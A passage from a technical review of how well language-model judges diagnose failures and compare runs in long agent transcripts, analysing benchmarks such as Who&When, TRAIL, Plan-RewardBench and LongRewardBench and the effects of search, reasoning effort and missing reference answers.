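Continual Search made judges less accurate on the short logs. On the 126 short Who&When logs, GPT-5.5 named the right step in 65 at first, in 55 after four turns of Continual Search, and in 62 after Passive Continuation. Opus fell from 47 to 44 under both procedures. On AgentRx's 29 customer-service runs, Continual Search reduced GPT-5.5's correct answers from nine to seven and Opus's from 12 to 11.

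Raj and colleagues explain that the judge has usually read all of a short log before it first answers, so further turns bring no new evidence and only put pressure on it to change its verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, supports this explanation. The researchers challenged the verdicts of nine models on tasks such as detecting toxic or machine-written text. Mild doubt alone changed between 10% and 45% of verdicts, depending on the task. Pressure turned right answers into wrong ones far more often than the reverse. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary verdicts.

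Another possible cause is the rule that an answer may only move to an earlier step. A judge that already has the right step when the third turn begins can only keep it or move to a wrong one. Passive Continuation has no such rule, which might be why GPT-5.5 lost only three correct answers with it on Who&When, instead of ten. The two results also differ in more than log length, because the search prompts for short logs instruct the judge to test each candidate mistake, while those for MegaRCA-Mix instruct it to open unread files.

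A developer using Continual Search should therefore check how much of the record the judge has left unread before asking it to continue. On a log of 2,400 tokens, the first answer is likely to be the best.

### The largest records

Raj and colleagues divided the records in MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench into thirds by file size, as they did with TRAIL. Opus's scores fell as records grew on all three benchmarks, both for first answers and after Continual Search. In the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix, Continual Search didn't change the average score. The median record in that third is 3.4 megabytes, which is probably around 900,000 tokens.

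This is a poor result for a method designed for very large records, but each third of MegaRCA-Mix has only about 17 trials. A score near 0.5 on 17 trials has a standard error of roughly 0.12, almost as large as the average gain from searching. A net gain of zero could also mean that two diagnoses improved and two got worse. On TRAIL, where each third has about 49 traces, searching still helped in the third with the largest traces. It produced no gain in the corresponding third of TELBench, but that third has only 11 runs.

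The mix of tasks may also differ between small and large records, as it may on LongRCA Bench. Still, none of the three benchmarks provides evidence that searching keeps accuracy from falling as records grow.

The results also don't show whether searching is better than reading everything, because Raj and colleagues never put a whole record into the judge's prompt. The median record would have taken up less than a third of a million-token window. With the full text in its prompt, Opus could not have left a file unopened, but it might have had more trouble using what it read. Continual Search beat a shorter search by the same judge, but judging from the whole transcript might have scored above or below both.

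*SAFARI*, an ICML 2026 paper, comes closer to this comparison. It contrasts methods that load the full transcript with a judge that reads and searches parts of it and keeps notes between turns. The paper reports that this judge beat the best earlier results by 20% on Who&When and by 19% on the GAIA part of TRAIL, the latter with a budget of only 25,000 tokens. When the fault lay outside the model's context window, at five times its length, the judge still had a precision of 0.58.

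That last result shows that tools can help a judge work on longer transcripts, but a judge that has to load the full transcript could not have handled that length. The gains on Who&When and TRAIL are more relevant to whether a large context window is enough, since most of those transcripts would fit in one. Even there, gains over the best earlier results may come partly from a different model or prompt rather than from the tools.

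## Choosing the better of two: Plan-RewardBench and LongRewardBench

Developers often need to know only which of several runs to keep, not why a run failed. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two candidates for the same task and picks the better one. Guessing is right half the time, so 60% accuracy is poor here, though it would be excellent in failure attribution on long runs.

Judges often favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt, so evaluators usually show each pair twice, in both orders, and average the results. If the verdict flips with the order on a share f of the pairs, and the judge is right on a share a of the rest, its accuracy is

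Acc = (1 − f)a + f/2,

because, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, every flipped pair contributes exactly 50%. A judge that always picks the first candidate therefore scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. If a judge scores well below 50% on many pairs, either it keeps preferring the worse candidate, or it fails to give a usable verdict and the evaluator counts that as an error.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each candidate alone, and the higher score wins. This takes less compute when there are many candidates. Scoring eight runs takes eight readings, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 readings, each about twice as long.

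Both kinds of judgment are also used to train agents. The agent attempts a task several times, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in the attempts the judge preferred. In *ArenaRL* (2026), a judge compares pairs of runs in both orders, and a tournament turns the results into a ranking, which replaces absolute scores as the training signal. If such a judge became unreliable on long runs, it would train the agent badly on the tasks that take longest.

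Reading two transcripts at once halves the length available to each. If a model's window is W tokens and the evaluator reserves R for instructions, tool descriptions and the reply, each transcript can have at most (W − R)/2 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 has 872,000 tokens left after reserving room for its longest reply, which allows at most 436,000 per transcript. Two records of the median length in MegaRCA-Mix would fit, since together they take up 572,000 tokens. Effective context is halved too, so a judge that stays accurate up to 128,000 tokens can compare runs of only about 64,000 each.

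### Plan-RewardBench: pairs of agent runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents. The tasks involve planning, recovering from tool errors, refusing unsafe requests, and noticing that the available tools don't help. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models. The researchers made the rest by inserting faults, such as a dropped budget limit, or by having a model edit a good run slightly. These edits changed only what the agent wrote, not the tool calls or results, so the worse run can look almost identical to the better one.

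Language models also supplied the labels. A panel of models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, keeping a pair only if a separate comparison confirmed the order. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task, but that doesn't measure how often they agreed with the models' labels. If the panel misread some long runs, the labels would be least reliable on the pairs meant to test length.

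Wang and colleagues tested 21 judges. Six were scalar reward models, which are trained to give a single run a numerical score. The other 15 read both runs together. Three of these were trained to compare answers, and 12 were general language models. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, 70.0%, although it had also produced some of the runs. A scalar model with 70 billion parameters scored 69.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 68.5%.

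Even a judge at this level is useful. In another benchmark, an agent attempted each task four times. Picking an attempt at random gave a success score of 49.3, and picking with a perfect judge would have given 61.5. Picking with Qwen-Plus as the judge gave 55.1, which is about half of the possible gain.

### Does reading two runs at once cause the drop?

Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges scored below 50%. It fell most steeply for the judges that read both runs together and more gradually for the scalar models. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is that putting two full runs in one prompt doubles the amount of text.

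The benchmark's length statistics support part of this. Its longest single run, including tool descriptions, has 29,622 tokens, so any input above 32,000 must contain two runs. Only the pairwise judges read inputs that long. The scalar models may therefore have declined more gently simply because they read less, and they might also have collapsed if given a single run of 40,000 tokens.

The drop is probably based on few pairs. Only three of the benchmark's seven task groups contain runs long enough for a pair to exceed 32,000 tokens. In two of those groups, the longest runs on each side add up to only 34,000 to 36,000 tokens, and the average pair in each of the three groups has 9,000 to 13,000. The paper's discussion of the drop doesn't give the number of pairs at each length. If there were only ten pairs above 32,000 tokens, a judge that is right 60% of the time would score below 50% about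 one time in six. With 15 pairwise judges, two or three could score below 50% through bad luck alone.

Longer pairs also come from harder tasks. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on easy planning tasks with a single user request, where runs average about 1,200 tokens. It scored 45.8% on hard planning tasks with several user requests, where runs average about 6,500 tokens. A pair of these longer runs totals about 13,000 tokens, far below the length at which the supposed collapse occurs. Qwen-Plus still scored 68.8% on the same hard tasks, so much of GPT-5's low score must be due to something other than input length.

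The results by number of turns fit the explanation even less well.

| Turns in run | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

On runs with more than 30 turns, the judges that read two runs at once did better than on the shortest runs, while the scalar models, which read one at a time, fell almost to chance. This suggests that doubling the text is not the main problem, since it should have hurt the judges that read both runs more. The comparison is rough, because the mix of tasks differs between rows and turn count doesn't measure length exactly, since one tool result can be longer than twenty short messages.

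Reading candidates together can also help, because the judge can see where they differ. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies in which language models judged more reliably when they assessed items jointly. If two runs are identical up to step 80, a judge that reads both can focus on what happens after that point. A pointwise judge has to give two nearly identical transcripts different scores without knowing which passage matters.

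Comparing the scalar models with the language-model judges cannot show which effect is stronger, because they differ in training as well as in what they read. An evaluator would have to give the same judge both transcripts in each pair together, and then each one separately. Plan-RewardBench's pairs total roughly 7.6 million tokens, so at $2 per million input tokens, reading them together in both orders and then separately would cost about $45, plus the cost of the verdicts. Doubling plausibly causes some of the decline, but Plan-RewardBench does not establish this.

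### LongRewardBench: long documents and short answers

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongRewardBench, which tests judges with long source material. Each item has a document or other context of up to 128,000 tokens, a question about it, and answers for the judge to compare. In 1,000 items, the judge chooses the better of two answers, on tasks such as answering questions, summarising, citing sources and debugging code. In the other 900, it ranks two to four answers.

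LongRewardBench uses automatic measures to decide which answer is better, such as how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. To make the answers differ in quality, the researchers sometimes removed the relevant documents, cut off part of the text or added distracting passages before a model answered. The better answer typically scored 40% to 80% higher than the worse one, so these pairs should be easier to tell apart than the near-identical runs in Plan-RewardBench.

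The original results by length vary enormously between judges.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Hermes-3 70B | 61.4% | 20.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing on a two-way choice would score about 50%, so confusion about the answers cannot explain a score of 9.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute the scores below chance to replies that broke the required format, and Gemma-2's zeros probably come from inputs that exceeded its short context window. Long inputs can therefore stop a judge from giving any verdict, but these scores are a poor measure of how well it compares answers.

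The mix of tasks changes with length, so we also can't conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro judges better when it has more to read. In the benchmark as a whole, safety questions and summaries make up 60% of the 4,000-token items, while questions about a single document make up 45% of the 128,000-token items. Gemini scored 37.9% on safety and 65.4% on question answering, so a shift from safety to question answering could by itself raise its average.

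Training on long examples greatly helped small judges. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 25.2% to 87.0% at 128,000 tokens, though its score on a set of short comparisons fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Some of the gain presumably came from learning to reply in the right format. To get reliable training labels, Tang and colleagues had strong models judge a shortened context containing only the relevant passages, then restored the rest of the text.

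### The 2026 rerun

Subramanian (2026) ran newer judges on part of LongRewardBench in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. The study is mainly about decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. One of them, Kev-4B, has 4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a stronger, commercial decision model. Subramanian also tested general models, including GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 results here are without extended reasoning; with reasoning, its overall score was only 1.4 points higher.

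The sample has 243 pairs in five length groups of 59, 59, 57, 51 and 17. Kev-4B has an input limit of 65,536 tokens, so the published results by length leave out 27 items that exceeded it.

| Judge | 4K (59 items) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
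| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |

Subramanian describes GPT-5.6 as staying at about 81% at every length, while Kev-4B fell from 78.0% to 44.4%. The last column is weak evidence for that contrast because it covers only nine items, of which GPT-5.6 got eight right and Kev-4B got four. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 52% to nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 and from 14% to 79% for Kev-4B. Even with all 17 items, the standard error would be about ten points for a judge with a true accuracy of 80%.

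The evidence for Kev-4B's decline is stronger at shorter lengths. Its accuracy fell 18.7 points between the first two groups, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Over all 216 items, GPT-5.6 was 18.5 points more accurate, a lead too large to be chance. A small judge seems to lose accuracy on inputs that a frontier model handles well, and the loss begins at only 8,000 tokens.

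Pooling the groups gives a more useful comparison for GPT-5.6. The model was right on 83.9% of the 118 items in the two shortest groups and about 79% of the 125 items in the three longest, including those Kev-4B rejected. The five-point difference is about one standard error, so it is consistent with no effect of length but also with a true loss of as much as 15 points.

The 27 rejected items were all too long for Kev-4B, which has a limit of 65,536 tokens. The group sizes imply that nine came from the 16K group, ten from the 32K group and eight from the 64K group, so the labels evidently understate the length of some items. GPT-5.6's overall scores with and without these items imply that it judged about 83% of them correctly. This is better evidence than its score of eight out of nine that it can handle more than 64,000 tokens.

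But these very long items may be easier. By the same calculation, Jev was right on 85% of them, compared with 69% of the others. If they are easier, GPT-5.6's flat results could hide some loss of accuracy from length. GPT-5.6 also saw each pair in only one order, so its scores may include some bias towards one position.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

On Plan-RewardBench, judges' performance seemed to collapse above 32,000 tokens, while on LongRewardBench, GPT-5.6 showed no clear loss on inputs twice as long. One reason for the difference is the choice of judges. Wang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, many of them much smaller. Kev-4B, a weak judge, also lost a lot of performance on long inputs in LongRewardBench.

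The material also differs. In LongRewardBench, the judge knows from the question what to look for and can check a claim in either short answer against the document. To compare two agents' runs, the judge has to follow what each agent knew and did at every stage. Suppose two agents order the monitors from the first section and both finish within budget, but one ignores a change the user made to the delivery address halfway through. The final messages may not reveal the mistake, so the judge has to notice the new address and check which run used it. This is more like the state-tracking tasks in *LEAPS* than a recall test.

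Pairwise judging also adds little text when the answers are short. With a 60,000-token document and two 500-token answers, judging the answers together instead of one at a time raises the input from 60,500 tokens to 61,000. With two 60,000-token agent runs, it raises the input from 60,000 tokens to 120,000. The results for GPT-5.6 therefore don't show that it could compare two agent runs of that length.

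On some comparisons, a frontier model in 2026 is not visibly worse at judging around 64,000 tokens than at judging shorter inputs. Neither benchmark tests anything close to the 500,000 tokens a judge would have to read to compare two runs of 250,000 tokens each.

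## Whether more reasoning makes a better judge of long transcripts

Letting GPT-5.6 reason before it answered raised its accuracy on LongRewardBench by only 1.4 points, or about three pairs. Subramanian found a much larger effect on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct answer from two of ordinary length. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% there, and from 74.4% to 91.2% on a test of picking a correct answer out of sixteen.

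Long inputs may make reasoning less useful, but the tasks also differ. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell which answers are correct, so a reasoning judge does better by solving the problem itself. When Subramanian gave 14 non-reasoning judges a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Reasoning apparently helped on JudgeBench mostly by giving the judge the correct answer.

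A judge may know the correct answer to a task and still not know which step made the agents fail. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answer to the agents' question, it did little or no better at attributing failures from whole Who&When logs. The gains on short benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to failure attribution, which needs a different kind of reasoning.

### What reasoning can and cannot add

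Reasoning lets a judge keep written notes. In the monitor run, it could list every suspicious step, such as a mistyped postcode at step 5, the misread price at step 12 and the copied price at step 96, and then check whether the agent later fixed each one. It would cross out the postcode if the agent corrected it at step 60, and the copied price because the price was already wrong before it was copied. It could also keep a running record of what the order sheet contained, instead of working that out from 150 steps at once.

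None of this helps with a step that never gets onto the list. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash used RCTA on LongRCA Bench, the text fetched for its final decision left out the true root in 37% of runs. Better reasoning at that stage would probably not have helped in those runs.

Some errors do not appear in the transcript. Raj and colleagues point out that many agents run on proprietary models whose reasoning is hidden. If the monitor agent had misread the price in hidden reasoning and written nothing down until step 96, the judge would have to infer the earlier mistake without seeing it.

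Reasoning can also reinforce a bad first guess. Yen and colleagues describe how GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tried to predict a market movement from a row of figures. It found that the answer matched the last figure in two examples, treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of its 128,000-token input. A judge of the monitor run could similarly flag step 96 as suspect, find the same wrong price at step 140 and treat the match as confirmation.

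### How a reasoning budget runs out

A judge's reasoning has to fit within an output limit, so on a long enough transcript it must write less about each step or skip some steps. Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models an extra 16,000 tokens in their main tests. Spread evenly over a 150-step run, that is about 107 tokens per step, enough for a few sentences. Over the 728 steps of the longest run in LongRCA Bench, it is about 22 tokens per step, too few to state a suspicion and check it.

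On the cup-swapping task in *LEAPS*, one Qwen model wrote out the swaps one by one, reached an entry numbered 817 and ran out of tokens before it could answer, even though the prompt had told it to finish within the budget. Many other models also ran out of tokens on some tasks.

Running out of reasoning tokens does less damage if the evaluator can still get a verdict. Subramanian gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, 4,000 tokens to reason about short answers and forced a verdict when they ran out. Depending on the benchmark, 26% to 63% of its verdicts were forced, but reasoning still raised its JudgeBench accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0%.

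Frontier models can write longer replies. The limit for Claude Opus 4.7 is 128,000 tokens per reply, which would let a judge write about 175 tokens on each step of the 728-step run. The judge could also save tokens by writing only about suspicious steps, but it would then have to notice the right ones.

### Tests that change only the reasoning setting

The table compares experiments by Deshpande and colleagues, Raj and colleagues, Subramanian, and Yen and colleagues. Each experiment varies how much a model reasons but keeps the model and task the same.

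| Model | Task | Input length | Reasoning setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | TRAIL, GAIA traces | Mean 287,000 tokens | Low, medium, high | Error spans found: 33.1%, 37.3%, 53.5%. Joint accuracy: 7.1%, 10.4%, 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | TRAIL, after four turns of Continual Search | Median 100,000 tokens | Low, high, max | Category F1: about 0.505, about 0.505, 0.543 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | TRAIL, after four turns of Continual Search | Median 100,000 tokens | Low, high, max | Lowest at low, best at high, slightly worse at max |
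| GPT-5.6 | LongRewardBench | 4,000 to 64,000 tokens or more | None, medium | Accuracy up 1.4 points |
| Open-weight reasoning models | *LEAPS* (reading, not judging) | 64,000 and 128,000 tokens | Budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens | Some gains up to 16,000, then flat |

In the 2025 test with o3, which looks like the best case for reasoning, more reasoning helped the model find many more of the errors but did not produce more correct diagnoses. Deshpande and colleagues say that all three of TRAIL's measures fall as effort decreases, but joint accuracy, which requires both the right location and the right category, was highest at medium effort. Dividing joint accuracy by the share of error spans found suggests that o3 gave the right category for about 28% of the spans it found at medium effort and 17% at high effort.

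Even the gain in locating errors may be partly an artefact. If o3 reported more errors at high effort, it would have matched more of the annotated spans by chance. The F1 score for error categories, which penalises wrong reports, rose only from 0.264 to 0.296.

In the 2026 test, Opus 4.8 gained 0.038 at the highest setting, but its final scores varied by just as much when Raj and colleagues repeated the test, so chance could explain the whole gain. Sonnet 5's results don't support a gain either, since its score dropped slightly from high to max.

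Searching for four turns, by contrast, improved both models at every effort setting. Raj and colleagues conclude that diagnosing long runs is limited mainly by search, and that developers should use computation to read more evidence rather than to reason more per turn. But in their measurements, Opus's reasoning tokens also increased with each turn of searching, so the gain over four turns can't be attributed to reading alone.

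GPT-5.6's small gain on LongRewardBench is uncertain too. If reasoning changed whether its verdict was right on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the gain would be about two points, and the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about five points. Some of the benchmark's automatic labels are also probably wrong, and reasoning would not help a judge agree with those.

The *LEAPS* results fit the idea that reasoning helps up to a point. Performance on some tasks improved when the reasoning budget grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but doubling it again didn't help, and predictions of chess moves from 128,000-token inputs got worse. Recall hardly changed at any budget. The models tested were open-weight, so commercial models might respond differently.

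Nearly all of these tests compare some reasoning with more reasoning. Only the GPT-5.6 test includes a judge that doesn't reason, and the candidates in that test were short answers. The first few thousand tokens of reasoning could matter a great deal for judging agents even if the next 50,000 don't. More reasoning did usually help in the May 2026 study of long-transcript classification.

### Reasoning models and models that answer directly

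When Who&When came out in 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, then among the best reasoning models, were not accurate enough at failure attribution for practical use.

On TRAIL's GAIA traces, all the reasoning models except o1 beat GPT-4.1 and Meta's two Llama 4 models, which answer directly, at identifying both the location and the category of errors. Those reasoning models had joint accuracies from 4.7% to 18.3%, while GPT-4.1, the best of the direct models, scored 2.8%.

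On the much longer coding traces, this advantage mostly disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led on joint accuracy, but its F1 score for categories was 0.148, below GPT-4.1's 0.166 and Llama 4 Maverick's 0.191. This is weak evidence that reasoning stops helping on very long inputs, because there were so few traces and only two reasoning models could process them.

The results by type of error are more informative, and they suggest that reasoning helps more when a judge has to compare passages than when it has to spot a surface flaw. A tool selection error often shows up as a mismatch between what an agent planned and what its code did. On these errors, o3 had an F1 score of 0.53, while most models scored between 0 and 0.08. Formatting errors are usually visible in one place. On those, GPT-4.1 scored 0.43, while o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.23 to 0.31. However, some categories have very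 few examples, and these models differ in much besides reasoning.

Newer judges do better than older ones on the longer Who&When logs as well as the short ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on logs from both parts of the benchmark.

| Judge | Right step, short logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
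|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

GPT-4o scored at most 8.8% on the Magentic-One logs with any of the three basic methods. The last column covers only 28 logs, so Opus 4.8's score has a standard error of about nine points. Even so, all five models did much better than GPT-4o. These 28 logs average 29 steps, compared with roughly 50 for the full set of 58, so the longest ones may be missing.

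These models can all reason at length, but they are also larger, newer and better trained than GPT-4o. The comparison shows that judges got better at diagnosing runs of a few dozen steps, but not how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

### Judges trained on failures

Developers can also train a judge specifically to reason about failures. AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 labelled runs. The model attempts many diagnoses, and the training reinforces those that match the labels. Scout, the small judge from the Traverse project, also learned from labelled runs.

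Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compared AgenTracer with a method that involves no written reasoning and no training on failures. It needs two versions of one language model, from before and after reinforcement learning. For each token a that an agent wrote in context s, it calculates

A(s, a) = β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

where π is the probability the later version gives the token, π_ref is the probability the earlier version gives it, and β is a positive constant. A token scores high if training made it more likely. Oh and colleagues prove that, for a model trained to the optimum of its objective, this score equals the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than the model's average action at that point. They combine the token scores within each step and blame the step with the lowest result.

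On Who&When's Magentic-One logs, this score found the faulty step about as often as AgenTracer, a small model trained for the job. A judge can therefore locate some errors without writing out any reasoning. The comparison favours the score somewhat, because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task. To compute the score, a developer needs both versions of the model and their token probabilities, which companies rarely release.

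Training a judge on other kinds of reasoning may not help it judge agents. Oh and colleagues also tested ThinkPRM-14B, a judge trained on multi-step reasoning problems, by having it predict which customer-service runs had succeeded. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four agents, ThinkPRM-14B scored 0.52 on airline tasks and 0.59 on retail tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, scored 0.64 and 0.82.

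These results all come from runs far shorter than the records in MegaRCA-Mix. Training on short runs might teach a judge to recognise typical mistakes, but the judge could still lose track of a long run.

### Errors a model registers but does not name

A judge might register the faulty step while reading and then name a different one. Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven small open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They fed each model the Who&When logs and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier of the form

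s(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the standardised activations at one point in the model and w and b are learned from labelled logs. On new logs, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

They also tried to carry this information into the model's answer, a procedure they call grafting. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier text it draws on. Zheng and colleagues found the heads that most often focused on the labelled step in the training logs. On new logs, a vote across these heads selects a step, and grafting adjusts the model's activations to push its answer towards that step.

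| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

The ranges cover all seven models, and the probe beat the best prompt for each model on both sets of logs. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and argue that judges already contain much of the information they need.

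That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probe was trained on labelled logs, which the prompted models weren't given, so it could have learned that the labelled step tends to come early or to belong to a certain agent. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with a rule that uses position alone. The probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model found the right step in 36.5% of short logs, not far below the 47.6% for a model 14 times as large. A model that small probably doesn't understand most of these failures, which makes it more likely that the probe relies on a simple pattern.

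These models also process text from start to finish, so their activations at the end of a step reflect only the text up to that point. In the monitor run, a probe would have to score step 12 without information about the failed payment or a possible repair. It might detect that something looks wrong at step 12, but it couldn't check whether that mistake caused the failure.

The study still makes it plausible that judges lose useful information between reading a step and giving an answer. Extended reasoning might recover some of it, since a judge that lists several candidate steps has more chances to include the right one. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, and none of the seven models was a reasoning model.

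### Reasoning or reading

The argument that judges need more reasoning rests on cases where they had the evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong. V4-Flash often named the wrong step even when RCTA had fetched the right one. On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 gained as much from reconsidering its answer as from searching further, which suggests that more reasoning could still improve its judgments.

The case for reading more rests on gains made by giving the same model better access to the evidence. RCTA raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on LongRCA Bench from 17% to 30%. Opus 4.8 improved on MegaRCA-Mix when it had to open the remaining files, but hardly at all when it only reconsidered its answer. No change in reasoning-effort setting has produced a gain that large for a 2026 judge on agent transcripts.

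For judges that already reason, the evidence somewhat favours using extra computation to read more rather than to reason more. This conclusion is tentative because only one of the effort tests used 2026 judges on agents' transcripts, and those judges chose what to read. Reading and reasoning also depend on each other, since a judge decides what to open next by thinking about what it has seen, and each new file gives it more to think about.

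One experiment would do much to separate them. An evaluator could take 200 runs from LongRCA Bench and have one model judge each run four times, using the whole transcript and using RCTA, each at low and maximum reasoning effort. The input would be roughly 54 million tokens, or about $540 at GPT-6 Astra's price, plus the cost of the reasoning. If RCTA's lead nearly vanished at maximum effort, reasoning could replace much of the structure. If the lead stayed at about 13 points, a judge that reasons at length would still need help reading the transcript.

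## Judging errors that length does not explain

A judge can read every step of a transcript, reason about it at length and still be wrong. The transcript may lack a fact the judge needs, or the judge's instructions may give it no way to report what it found. A larger context window doesn't fix either problem. If such errors are common, some of the failures that developers blame on long transcripts would also occur on short ones.

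### Separating the causes

An evaluator can measure these causes separately on one set of runs. Let A(n, k) be a judge's accuracy on transcripts of length n, with k = 1 if the judge also receives the missing facts and k = 0 if it does not. Its error rate on long transcripts without those facts then splits into three parts:

1 − A(long, 0) = [A(short, 0) − A(long, 0)] + [A(short, 1) − A(short, 0)] + [1 − A(short, 1)].

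Some of a judge's error comes from length, some from missing facts, and the rest from other causes, including weak reasoning, unclear rules and doubtful labels. Labels can be doubtful because people often disagree about the root step. Suppose a judge scores 50% on long transcripts, 65% on short versions of the same runs, and 85% on the short versions with the missing facts added. Length then accounts for 15 of its 50 points of error, missing facts for 20, and other causes for 15.

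The evaluator could vary only length in the monitor run by inserting steps in which the agent compares more suppliers, leaving the misread price as it is. To vary only the facts, the evaluator could add the text of the supplier's page to a record that lacked it. That page also lengthens the input, so a fair control would add an equally long page that doesn't help. The evaluator should also measure A(long, 1), because a missing fact might matter more, or less, in a long transcript.

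Some earlier tests, including the May 2026 study of long-transcript classification, varied only length. Two other studies left the run unchanged but gave judges information they had been missing. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provided a reference answer, and *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges inspect the environment in which the agent had worked. Neither study varied length while holding the item fixed, so neither shows how much of the error comes from length and how much from missing information.

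### A missing reference answer

Each of the 3,808 items in AgentJudgeBench is a request to an agent in a business setting, such as IT support. The agent has 8 to 19 tools, and the correct plan uses only two to five calls, so long runs can't explain the judge's errors. Each request comes in easy, medium and hard wordings. The hard wording is vaguer, but the correct calls stay the same.

Five models wrote plans, and six models, one of which had also written plans, judged them. A program scored each plan from 0 to 1 on four criteria (tools, arguments, order and coverage) by comparing it with the reference. The judges scored the same criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge's alignment is the average of 1 − |p − ℓ|, where p is the program's score and ℓ is the judge's. The next table averages the published alignment scores over the five models that wrote plans.

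| Judge | Easy, no reference | Easy, reference | Hard, no reference | Hard, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 90.6% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.4% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7% | 85.1% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% |

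Without a reference, the smallest judge came within two points of GPT-5.4 on hard requests. Verma and colleagues say judges of all sizes converge at 77% to 82% alignment, and call this a structural ceiling. But alignment depends heavily on which model wrote the plans. It was 69% to 73% on plans by SmolLM3-3B, the weakest writer, and 83% to 85% on plans by Llama 3.3 70B.

The prompt may explain much of this, because it set full marks as the default for judges without a reference. A judge that always gives full marks has ℓ = 1, so its match is p and its alignment equals the average quality of the plans. Six judges that rarely depart from full marks would therefore have similar alignment even if some understood the plans much better than others. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment on hard requests rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest writers and by at most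 one point for the other three. They conclude that difficulty is the main cause for capable writers. Even so, readers can infer little about a judge's skill from a score near 80% without knowing what a judge that always gives full marks would score.

On hard requests, the reference answer raised alignment for five judges by one to five points and slightly lowered it for Gemini. On easy requests, it lowered alignment for four of the six judges, including Gemini by 5.6 points. Verma and colleagues think the stronger judges focused too much on the order of calls in the reference and penalised plans that did the same work in another order. But the program also compares the order of calls with the reference, position by position, so this can explain the lower alignment only if the judges were harsher than the program, for example by giving 0 where it gave partial credit.

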